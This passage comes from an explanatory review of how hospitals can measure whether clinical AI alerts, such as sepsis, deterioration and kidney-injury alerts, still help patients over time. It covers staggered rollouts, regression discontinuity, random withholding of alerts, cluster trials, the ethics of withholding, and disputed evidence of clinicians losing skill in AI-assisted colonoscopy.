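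In principle, the data could support a better test. The first five wards used the alert for about 20 months, and five other wards had no alert until the last period. But at the planned size, five wards would have only about 23 deaths in a two-month period, and chance alone would move that count by about five in either direction. The researchers would have to combine many wards and periods to see even a large change.

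Spillover probably made the measured effect of the alerts smaller. Arabi and colleagues launched a sepsis awareness campaign in all five hospitals at the start, so staff on wards still waiting for the alerts heard the same message. Some patients also moved between wards. Nurses acknowledged an alert for 12.2% of the patients in the no-alert group who met the alert rule, although those alerts should have been hidden from staff.

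Other results were mixed. After adjustment, fewer patients with the alert needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but more had a cardiac-arrest call, started kidney replacement therapy or caught *C. difficile*. A hospital that monitored only deaths would miss those possible harms.

### Nineteen hospitals in California

The rollout best suited to detecting a fading effect was mostly not randomised. Kaiser Permanente Northern California piloted a model called Advance Alert Monitor at two of its 21 hospitals, then introduced it at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluates it. Every hour, the model estimates a ward patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk is 8% or more, it alerts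 remote nurses, who review the record and, if necessary, call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.

The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of training teams determined the order of the other 16. This was better than letting each hospital choose its own date, because the dates depended less on each hospital's recent performance.

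The researchers ran the model retrospectively on everyone's records to find patients who would have triggered an alert before their hospital had the system. They compared 28,462 such hospital stays with 15,487 in which the alert was live:

| | Alert live | No alert yet | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
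| Death within 30 days of admission, patients who never reached the threshold | – | – | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |

The second row checks for spillover, in case staff were neglecting other patients to answer alerts. There was no sign of it.

The main analysis had a level for each hospital, a smooth curve for calendar time and one constant effect for the programme. That makes it a close relative of the two-way fixed effects regression, so any worsening at the early hospitals could count in the programme's favour. The paper gives deaths before and after activation for each hospital. Grouped by how long the hospitals had used the system when the study ended in February 2019, and without any adjustment, they look like this:

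| Hospitals, in order of adoption | Longest exposure | Mortality before | Mortality after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 21–31 months | 21.7% | 16.6% | 5.1 |
| 4th to 11th | 7–17 months | 20.7% | 15.6% | 5.1 |
| 12th to 19th | 1–6 months | 20.1% | 12.4% | 7.7 |

Mortality fell most at the hospitals with the least exposure to the alert. A benefit that faded with time would produce this pattern, but so could other factors. The last eight hospitals had the live alert only in the final six months, when mortality may have been lower everywhere. The researchers also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study did, as its maximum length of 3.6 years suggests, some deaths could have been missed among patients from the last month, when all 19 hospitals had the alert. Those patients make up a much larger share of the patients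 treated with the alert live at late-adopting hospitals than at early-adopting ones.

Analyzing outcomes by how long each hospital had used the system could help separate these explanations. On 12 November 2018, six hospitals were still waiting for the system, while the first had used it for 27 months and the second for almost 22. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare long exposure with no exposure in the same months, which neither the San Diego nor the Palma study could do. But only one hospital had used the system for more than two years while others were still waiting, so a change there might reflect local events.

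Even a clear result would apply to the whole programme rather than to the model alone, because each hospital also got round-the-clock rapid-response nurses with no patients of their own. The researchers found no consistent changes in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

### Rollouts with little overlap

A staggered rollout is useful only while some sites have the model and others don't. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs hospitals in New Jersey, announced results from 11 hospitals using the Epic Deterioration Index. This model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid-response team when the score reaches the highest category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. The share of these patients' hospital stays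 with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so staff were acting on the alerts.

RWJBarnabas Health spent several years developing its approach, including a pilot at its main academic hospital, and then quickly introduced the tool at the other ten. A quick rollout gets a helpful tool to patients sooner, but it leaves few months in which waiting hospitals can serve as controls. The comparison is then mostly between an earlier period and a later one, which has all the problems described in earlier sections. For example, the index includes vital signs and nurses' assessments, so if newly trained staff checked patients more often, they might have put more mildly ill people into the high-risk group. The health system attributes the benefit to training, awareness and alerts working together. A before-and-after average also could not show whether the benefit is fading.

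The lack of overlap is explicit in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a study of three smaller South Korean hospitals. The hospitals introduced DeepCARS, a model that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, on different dates. The study covers 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025. After adjustment, the rate of cardiac arrest on the wards was 21% lower with the model (relative rate 0.79, 95% interval 0.65–0.96), and the rate of death in hospital was 15% lower (0.85, 0.79–0.90).

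The main analysis adjusted for season but not calendar year, because patients with and without the model overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024. It therefore has no λₜ, the term that removes changes shared by all sites. Although the rollout was staggered, the result is a before-and-after comparison that pools three hospitals.

A steady national fall in mortality could produce much of the 15% reduction. In a 42-month study, the midpoint of the period before deployment is always 21 months earlier than the midpoint of the period after it, whatever the adoption date. If mortality were falling by about 9% a year for other reasons, the whole reduction would appear even if the model had no effect. A fall of 4% a year, like the earlier trend at one of the English trusts in the previous section, would account for nearly half of it.

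The researchers argue that a single national event is unlikely to explain better outcomes at three hospitals with different adoption dates. This is a fair argument against one event as the explanation, such as the 2024 disruption to Korean healthcare, which overlapped with almost the whole period after deployment at one hospital. But it doesn't rule out a gradual trend, which would make outcomes at every hospital look better after any date.

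The study also matched patients with and without the model from the same hospital and calendar year. In this smaller matched group, deaths were 29% lower (0.71, 0.57–0.89), and the reduction in cardiac arrests was not significant (0.73, 0.40–1.32). The matching removes most of a slow trend. But patients from the same hospital and year can differ in exposure only if the hospital adopted the model that year, so the analysis compares the months before and after adoption at each hospital. It covers less than a year of use and cannot reveal a later decline. Four authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

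When no other hospital is available for comparison, some hospitals look for a control group among their own patients. In *Multicenter Impact of a Real-Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, Edelson, Rhodes and colleagues compared the 12 months before seven hospitals introduced a model called eCART with the 12 months after, leaving out a three-month phase-in at each. Mortality fell by 42% among patients with high scores, and patients with low scores did not show the same benefit. Mortality also fell more where staff followed the new procedures more closely.

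This comparison requires parallel trends between very sick patients and much healthier ones. If the hospitals began sending more dying patients to hospices, deaths in hospital would fall steeply among patients with high scores and hardly at all among the rest, even if the model had no effect. Patients with scores just above and just below the alert threshold would be more comparable.

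## Comparisons at the alert threshold and by random withholding

Suppose a sepsis model alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 60. A patient with a score of 59 triggers no alert, while a patient admitted the same month with a score of 60 does. A bad flu season, a shortage of nurses or a new coding rule affects them both. If mortality in month t is B(t) without an alert and B(t) + E(t) with one, the difference is E(t), the alert's effect, however much B(t) has changed since deployment. The designs in the last two sections had to estimate that change from older records or other hospitals.

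An influence cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both groups equally. A coding rule that drops mild cases will remove more patients with low scores than with high ones, so the two groups need to be alike. Analysts can make them nearly alike by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, or by randomly choosing whose alerts staff see.

### Regression discontinuity

A *regression discontinuity* design compares people just above and just below the score that triggers an alert. Here are some invented results for a cut-off of 60:

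| Score | Alert | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | No | 15.5% |
| 55–60 | No | 18.5% |
| 60–65 | Yes | 18.5% |
| 65–70 | Yes | 21.5% |

The two middle groups have the same mortality, which makes the alert look useless. But patients with higher scores are sicker, and on each side of the cut-off mortality rises by 0.6 points for every point of score. The analyst therefore fits a line to each side and extends both to 60. The lower line reaches 20.0% and the upper line 17.0%, so the alert cuts mortality by 3.0 points among patients who score 60. In one equation,

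Y = α + τD + β₁(S − c) + β₂(S − c)D + ε,

where S is the score, c the cut-off, D is 1 at or above the cut-off and 0 below it, and τ is the jump.

The *bandwidth* is how far from the cut-off the analyst looks. A wide band includes more patients, but mortality may not follow a straight line across it, and the analyst can mistake a curve for a jump. A narrow band avoids this but makes the estimate noisier. Many analysts also give patients less weight the further they are from the cut-off. The method needs a lot of data at any bandwidth. If scores are evenly spread and all patients count equally, the estimate has about four times the variance of a simple comparison of the same patients, because the analyst has to project each line to the edge of its data.

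The result is a *local effect*, which applies to patients at the cut-off. It is weak evidence about the alert's effect on a patient who scores 90, because staff would probably recognise that patient as very ill without an alert.

Nurses can spoil the comparison by remeasuring a borderline breathing rate until the score drops below 60, because the patients on either side are then no longer alike. This should leave too many patients just below 60, and a *McCrary test* checks for that excess. The analyst can also check that average age and the rate of earlier illnesses do not jump at 60, since an alert cannot change them.

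The comparison can also mislead if something else happens at the same score. If hospital policy also calls for a senior doctor at 60, τ measures the combined effect of the alert and the doctor. Analyzing patients from before deployment should reveal an older policy of this kind, because outcomes would already have jumped at 60, but it will not reveal a policy that began with the alert.

### The Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford

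Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The Epic Deterioration Index, which the New Jersey hospitals in the previous section also used, scores each patient from 0 to 100 on 31 clinical measures. When the score reached 65, an alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. The hospital introduced the alert in four general medical units during 2021, and the study covers 9,938 patients admitted to those units between January 2021 and November 2022.

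Because each patient has many scores, the researchers used the highest one before any bad event. The main analysis includes the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65.

| Outcome during the hospital stay | Change at a score of 65, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest (main outcome) | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
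| Any of these, or death | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
| Death | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |

The design passed its checks. Patients did not bunch on either side of a score of 65, and their age, other illnesses and the timing of their highest score did not change abruptly there. Among patients whose scores the software calculated but showed to no one, the main outcome was 2.7 points higher just above 65, a difference well within what chance could produce (−3.7 to 9.1).

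The estimate is still fragile. A standard procedure chose a bandwidth of 6.09 points, which gave a reduction of 11.9 points. The researchers widened the bandwidth to 7 because one outlying value seemed to distort that choice. Every bandwidth they tried, from 1 to 15, showed an improvement, but the interval included zero at bandwidths above 9.

The main outcome also consists largely of staff decisions. A meeting between nurse and doctor may replace a rapid-response call without making the patient better. Deaths would be a firmer test, but the interval for deaths includes changes of up to about six points in either direction.

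Gallo and colleagues evaluated the alert, the meeting and the checklist as a package, so their result does not show that Epic's index is the best trigger for it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays and found that NEWS, which staff can work out by hand, predicted deterioration better than Epic's index. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the alert threshold in steps to learn whether the package helps patients with higher or lower scores.

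### Random withholding

*Random withholding* means hiding the model's output from staff for a randomly chosen share of cases. The software still scores every patient and records when any patient crosses the threshold. It should randomize once per hospital stay. If it randomized again every hour, most of the hidden alerts would appear an hour or two late.

*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* compared patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis whose alerts were sent to a rapid-response team with patients whose alerts were hidden. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden went to intensive care.

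A larger trial tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over 22 months at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The alerts follow a simple rule based on a blood test. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021) reports that 21.3% of the 3,059 patients with an alert and 20.9% of the 2,971 without one got worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 13% of the patients, those with alerts did worse. Physician's Weekly gives death rates of 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without for these hospitals. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance in 765 patients, but it comes from a small part of a trial that found no overall effect.

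*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies of these alerts, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, but three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often with alerts.

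### How small an effect withholding can detect

Suppose a model flags 12,000 patients a year, of whom 20% die. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is mortality and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with and without visible alerts. If the hospital hides alerts for 10%, n₁ is 10,800 and n₂ is 1,200. The square root comes to 1.22 percentage points, and the smallest detectable difference is 3.4 points.

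| Share hidden | Patients without visible alerts, per year | Smallest detectable difference, one year | Smallest detectable difference, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 3.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 6,000 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |

A difference of 3.4 points is large, since it means the alert prevents or causes about one death for every six that would otherwise occur. Hiding 25% of alerts instead of 10% lowers the detectable difference by a full point, but hiding 50% lowers it by less than half a point more.

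### Repeating the estimate every quarter

A trial at launch measures the model's effect at launch. To find out whether the effect is worsening, the hospital has to keep withholding some alerts and recalculate the difference. In this invented example, patients also become slightly sicker over two years:

| Quarter | Mortality, alerts hidden | Mortality, alerts shown | Effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
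| 1 | 20.0% | 16.0% | −4.0 |
| 4 | 20.6% | 19.6% | −1.0 |
| 8 | 21.4% | 24.4% | +3.0 |

Mortality among patients with visible alerts rises by 8.4 percentage points. It also rises by 1.4 points among patients with hidden alerts, so the other seven points come from the change in the alert's effect. A trial in the first quarter would have found a benefit of four points and stopped. A trial that ran for two years and reported a single average would have found a benefit of half a point, which looks like no effect.

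One quarter's estimate is too noisy to show this, so the analyst fits a line through all eight quarterly estimates. With 10% of alerts hidden, the standard error of the slope is 0.38 points a quarter. The hospital would have about a 76% chance of detecting a worsening of one point a quarter, as in the table, but about a 26% chance if the effect worsened half as fast. Hospitals that test the results every quarter also need the sequential methods described earlier to limit false alarms.

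Analysts can repeat a regression discontinuity in the same way without withholding any alerts, but they need many more patients. The interval in the Stanford study implies a standard error of about five points over 22 months. For a single quarter it would be about 13 points, so analysts could detect only a very large change. Hospitals with the same threshold could pool their data.

### Random encouragement

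Feng and colleagues, whose simulations of monitoring charts appeared earlier, mention encouragement designs as another option. In a *randomised encouragement* design, staff can see every alert, but the hospital gives a randomly chosen group an extra push to act on it. For example, a nurse might telephone the doctor about half of the flagged patients. Suppose staff act on 60% of alerts with a call and 40% without, and mortality is 19.4% with a call and 20.0% without. The effect of acting on an alert is then

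difference in mortality ÷ difference in the share acted on = −0.6 ÷ 0.20 = −3.0 points.

This result applies to patients whose care changed because of the call. It assumes that the call affects patients only by making staff act on the alert, and that the call never makes a doctor less likely to act. The first assumption fails if the call sends the doctor to the bedside for some other useful purpose.

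Nobody loses an alert under this design, but the estimate is much less precise, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the standard error by five. With 12,000 flagged patients split equally, the smallest detectable effect of acting on an alert is about ten points. A weaker encouragement makes the estimate even less precise, and encouragements are often weak. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the wording and pictures in a prompt to counsel smokers at NYU Langone Health in New York. No version significantly changed how often doctors acted on the prompt, so using those variations to estimate the effect of acting would mean dividing by almost zero.

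### Harm that both groups share

Comparing patients under the same staff misses any lost skill, as noted earlier, and any other change in habits that affects both groups.

Suppose that flagged patients would still have a mortality of 20% if the hospital had never deployed the model. After two years of relying on it, staff are slower to notice sepsis themselves, and mortality is now 23% when alerts are hidden and 21% when they are visible. Random withholding shows a benefit of two points, which is the expected rise in mortality if the hospital switched the model off tomorrow. But the model's total effect since deployment has been to raise mortality by one point. If staff kept losing skill, the measured benefit would keep growing.

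Regression discontinuity has the same weakness and another. A doctor who sees no alert for a patient with a score of 59 may conclude that the patient is safe and put off a test. This makes patients just below the threshold worse off than they would be without the model, and the analysis counts the gap as a benefit of the alert.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) note in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that the benefits of a risk score can also spread to patients without one, because staff may learn how the score behaves and apply the lesson to those patients. They suggest having each staff member treat only patients with scores or only patients without, for instance by randomising groups of staff.

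Randomising whole wards or hospitals captures habits that develop on the wards with the model, but it needs more patients. Patients on one ward tend to resemble each other, and this multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike they are. With 12,000 flagged patients on 40 wards, m is 300. If ρ is 0.01, the variance is about four times as large, and the smallest difference that a trial with half the wards in each group can detect goes from 2.0 points to 4.1.

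### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 units in four US hospitals, 37 to use the model and 37 to continue as usual. CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from how nurses keep records, because worried nurses check patients more often and write more notes. It shows doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon and updates the risk every hour. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025.

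The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower on units with the model (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% interval 0.532–0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent, which is consistent with staff acting sooner. NEJM Journal Watch reports unadjusted mortality of 0.55% with the model and 0.95% without it. The unadjusted comparison slightly overstates the model's benefit because the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive-care units and the other group only nine, a difference the adjusted analysis accounts for.

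The way the trial counted deaths is a greater concern. The analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there counted only as a transfer. Since the model increased transfers, it could have caused some deaths to be left out of the count, though this probably doesn't explain most of the difference in deaths. Adjusted for group size, the group with the model had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer counted deaths, so more than half of the difference would remain even if every extra transferred patient had died. Total deaths in each group, including those after a transfer, would show how much of the difference was real.

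The figures for length of stay are also inconsistent. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to an 8.6% reduction, as do the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours.

The trial helps with attribution because nurses on the usual-care units did not see the model's scores there, so the result includes the effects of any habits that nurses on the other units formed around the icon. The separation was incomplete, however, because patients moved between units often enough that the researchers had to assign each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Doctors may also work on several units. A year is also too short to detect a loss of skill that happens over several years.

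### The ethics of hiding alerts

A hospital deploys a model because it expects patients to benefit, so withholding scores means deliberately denying some patients that benefit, often without asking them. The risk is greater once staff depend on the alerts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, a hospital cannot withhold scores and must make do with a less accurate model. They find withholding easier to justify for conditions that are not life-threatening, such as tooth decay.

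The case for withholding alerts at random is that the hospital often doesn't know whether the model still helps. Doctors call this uncertainty *equipoise*, and it is the usual justification for randomised trials. The kidney alerts at Yale show that the uncertainty can be real even when an alert sounds obviously useful. A favourable trial at launch doesn't remove this uncertainty if the model's effect may have changed since.

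As a rough example, suppose the alert either lowers mortality among flagged patients by three percentage points or raises it by three, and nobody knows which. Hiding it from 1,200 of the 12,000 patients for a year causes 36 extra deaths if the alert helps and prevents 36 if it harms. If it harms, the hospital also has about a 69% chance of detecting this. Switching the alert off would then prevent 360 deaths in the following year, or about 248 on average after allowing for the chance of missing the harm. Withholding therefore saves lives on average if the chance that the alert is harmful exceeds 36 ÷ (36 + 36 + 248), or about one in nine. That chance would be lower than one in nine at a hospital with strong recent evidence of benefit, but might not be at one where sepsis deaths have been rising for two years.

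The 1,200 patients bear the risk while later patients get most of the benefit, so an average does not settle the question for them. The hospital can limit that risk by withholding alerts only for patients near the threshold, where the alerts' value is least certain, and by having an independent committee end the withholding as soon as the answer is clear.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it can be unethical *not* to withhold. They want the hospital to retrain the model on patients whose scores it has hidden, because the distortion described earlier would otherwise make the new scores inaccurate for everyone. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from inaccurate scores grows in proportion to the number of patients, N, if the hospital either never updates the model or retrains it on patients whose care the model has influenced. With a well-chosen withheld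 group and frequent updates, the harm grows only as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients means four times the harm instead of eight. But the proof assumes that a more accurate score always leads to better outcomes, and a hospital investigating a rise in deaths needs to test that assumption.

### Hospitals that randomise routinely

NYU Langone Health has made randomisation part of ordinary management. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) write in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* that in a single year it showed doctors millions of alerts and made about 19,000 telephone calls to discharged patients. Its team wanted to learn which of these routines worked. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that the team's testing programme completed ten randomised tests within a year, at an annual cost of $350,000.

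In one test, patients were randomly assigned to an old reminder about preventing blood clots, which appeared to every staff member who opened the record, or a new one that appeared only to the two doctors most responsible. According to NYU Langone Health's *Program to safely reduce VTE prophylaxis best practice alert firings*, the new version produced 80 fewer alerts a day with no increase in clots.

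Austrian and colleagues report that, to make such tests possible, the hospital's ethics board agreed that the team could usually certify them as quality improvement, without a separate review. The team set safety measures in advance and learned to randomise patients with the record system's own tools. Randomising whole clinics was harder. Before the tobacco test began, doctors in one group of clinics were already acting on 26% of prompts, compared with 21% in the other two groups, and a reorganisation of the clinics then disrupted the groups.

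These tests mostly compare two versions of an alert over a few weeks and measure clicks and prescriptions more often than deaths. A hospital could use the same tools to withhold a sepsis alert for a tenth of its patients over several years, as it would need to do to track a slow decline in outcomes.

NYU's influenza alert reminded nurses to order vaccinations and appeared about 23 times per patient per day. In a randomised test, new wording made almost no difference. The team then found a design fault that made the alert keep coming back. They judged it wrong to leave any nurses with the old version during a trial, so they gave everyone the corrected alert, which appeared 64% less often. But the share of patients who met the vaccination standard at discharge was 87.7% that autumn, compared with 90.8% during the randomised test the previous winter and spring. Because the hospital had stopped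 randomising, it had no patients on the old version for comparison and could not tell whether the new alert or the time of year was responsible.

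## A disputed case of lost skill in colonoscopy

Same-month comparisons miss the harm from lost skill. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination, and a doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them. Researchers in Poland reported signs of this in 2025, but studies in Japan and Norway have not found it.

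### The adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a benign growth that can become cancerous, and doctors usually remove any they find. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* (ADR) is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Hospitals track the ADR because the cancers that doctors fail to prevent are rare and take years to appear. The Hospitalist describes a study of patients whose colonoscopy had found nothing. Patients whose doctor had an ADR below the median of 28.3% later developed cancer at a rate of 3.10 cases per 10,000 person-years, compared with 1.79 for patients whose doctor was above the median. A single clinic would need many years of follow-up to detect a difference this small, but it can measure its ADR in a few months.

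Another study linked each extra point of ADR to a 3% lower risk of colorectal cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis and Treatment. A New Era*. If the same relation held for a decline, a six-point fall would raise the risk by about a fifth. But the relation may not be the same at every level. Pilonis and colleagues studied 789 Polish physicians and 485,615 patients, with a median follow-up of 10.2 years, according to the Institut national du cancer's *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*. Healio (2025) reports that patients had fewer cancers when their physician's ADR improved from below 26%, but not when it improved from a higher level.

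### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The four centres where the endoscopists worked introduced AI software for detecting polyps between 25 November and 14 December 2021, after which it was active only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

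| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The main result is the fall of 6.0 percentage points from the first row to the second (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The third row shows how a same-month comparison could mislead. A reader relying on it would conclude that the AI had raised detection by about three points, although detection across all examinations had dropped from 28.4% to 24.0% since the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the control groups had lost some of their skill.

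The third row is also consistent with a different explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI multiplied the ADR by 1.21. If it did the same in Poland, a rate of 25.3% with AI corresponds to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% observed. Detection would then have fallen about equally with and without AI. This could happen if doctors had become less thorough on all days or if the patients had changed.

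### Rival explanations

The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a trial that randomly assigns AI by date, with the software switching on or off automatically. ACCEPT is for screening patients, whereas this study used diagnostic examinations done on the same days. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether every later patient in the non-AI group had been randomised. Even perfect randomisation would make the two later groups comparable only with each other, not with the earlier patients.

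Those earlier patients were slightly older (median age 62, against 59) and less often male (38%, against 45%). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so these differences would affect the detection rate in opposite directions. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after AI was introduced, and adjusting for age and sex changed that figure only to 31%.

The adjusted analysis accounts for the patient's sex, whether the patient was over or under 60, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and each endoscopist's usual detection rate. It doesn't account for finer differences in age or, beyond alarm symptoms, for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

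These gaps matter because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. Budzyń and colleagues say this let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the whole increase came from these additional patients, they made up about 42% of the later group. They would account for the whole fall in detection only if doctors found adenomas in about 14% of them, half the usual rate. The study found roughly that rate in people under 60, but the median age fell by only three years. A change in patients could easily explain part of the fall, but is less likely to explain all of it.

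Workload is another possibility. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors doing nearly twice as many colonoscopies may have been rushed or tired. But the count leaves out screening examinations, so the doctors may have replaced one kind of work with another. For the earlier period, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations, and such similar numbers would rarely arise by chance. The paper describes them as all the eligible examinations, but each centre may have supplied a fixed number of records, in which case the near-doubling is weak evidence of a heavier workload. The time doctors spent withdrawing the camera would show whether they were hurrying, but the researchers had no data on it.

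The study also compares autumn with winter. With only three months of earlier data, the researchers couldn't estimate any existing trend or the usual effect of winter, and they had no centres without AI for comparison. All four centres adopted the software within 19 days of each other, so it is hard to separate its effect statistically from that of the change of season or the suspension of screening.

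Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods because experienced doctors' skills should not change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. Osmani asks whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill that quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers' own explanation, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, also describes a lapse in attention more than a loss of ability. A lapse would harm patients in the same way, but might be easier to reverse.

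The drop also varied widely between centres. The "after" figures here come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its total:

| Centre | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

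UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* takes this pattern to mean that the best performers lose the most. Budzyń and colleagues point out that it could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. However, regression to the mean should also have raised the low rates at centres 2 and 4, but both fell. It can explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why the average fell, unless the earlier period was unusually good overall.

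Finally, the interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points treats examinations by the same endoscopist as independent, which they are not. The adjusted analysis allows each endoscopist a different usual rate but assumes that AI affected all of them equally. The ADR of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. A stricter test would treat the four centres as the units, because the AI and the waiting-list patients arrived centre by centre. The average change is then a fall of 6.3 points, with an interval from a fall of 14.2 to a rise of 1.6. With only four centres, that test cannot rule out chance.

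### Three years in Japan

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did the examinations.

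The researchers used cumulative sums to follow detection over time. Detection without AI improved among doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced, and didn't change significantly among the others. Regression to the mean should have lowered the first group's detection rate, so their improvement is evidence against a large loss of skill.

But this study had no doctors unexposed to AI either. Endoscopists may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The study also excluded beginners and left out about 70% of the patients who had a colonoscopy. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial wrongly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, though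 all 19 in the Polish study were experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a different cause for concern in the Japanese data. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% and 3.0%. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts without and with AI as 31 and 16 cancers, and 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas. The published percentages appear to be shares of the growths found, and AI adds many small growths to that total. As shares of the 2,356 patients in each group, the cancer rates would be 1.3% and 0.7%, and the adenoma rates 3.4% and 3.1%. The gap in high-grade adenomas almost disappears on this measure, while the gap in cancers is smaller but would still be unlikely to arise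 by chance.

The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors should rarely have needed AI to see them. According to the reply, the gap came from unmeasured differences between the patients. If the matched patients still differed in how often they had cancer, they may also have differed in how often they had adenomas.

### New studies in 2026

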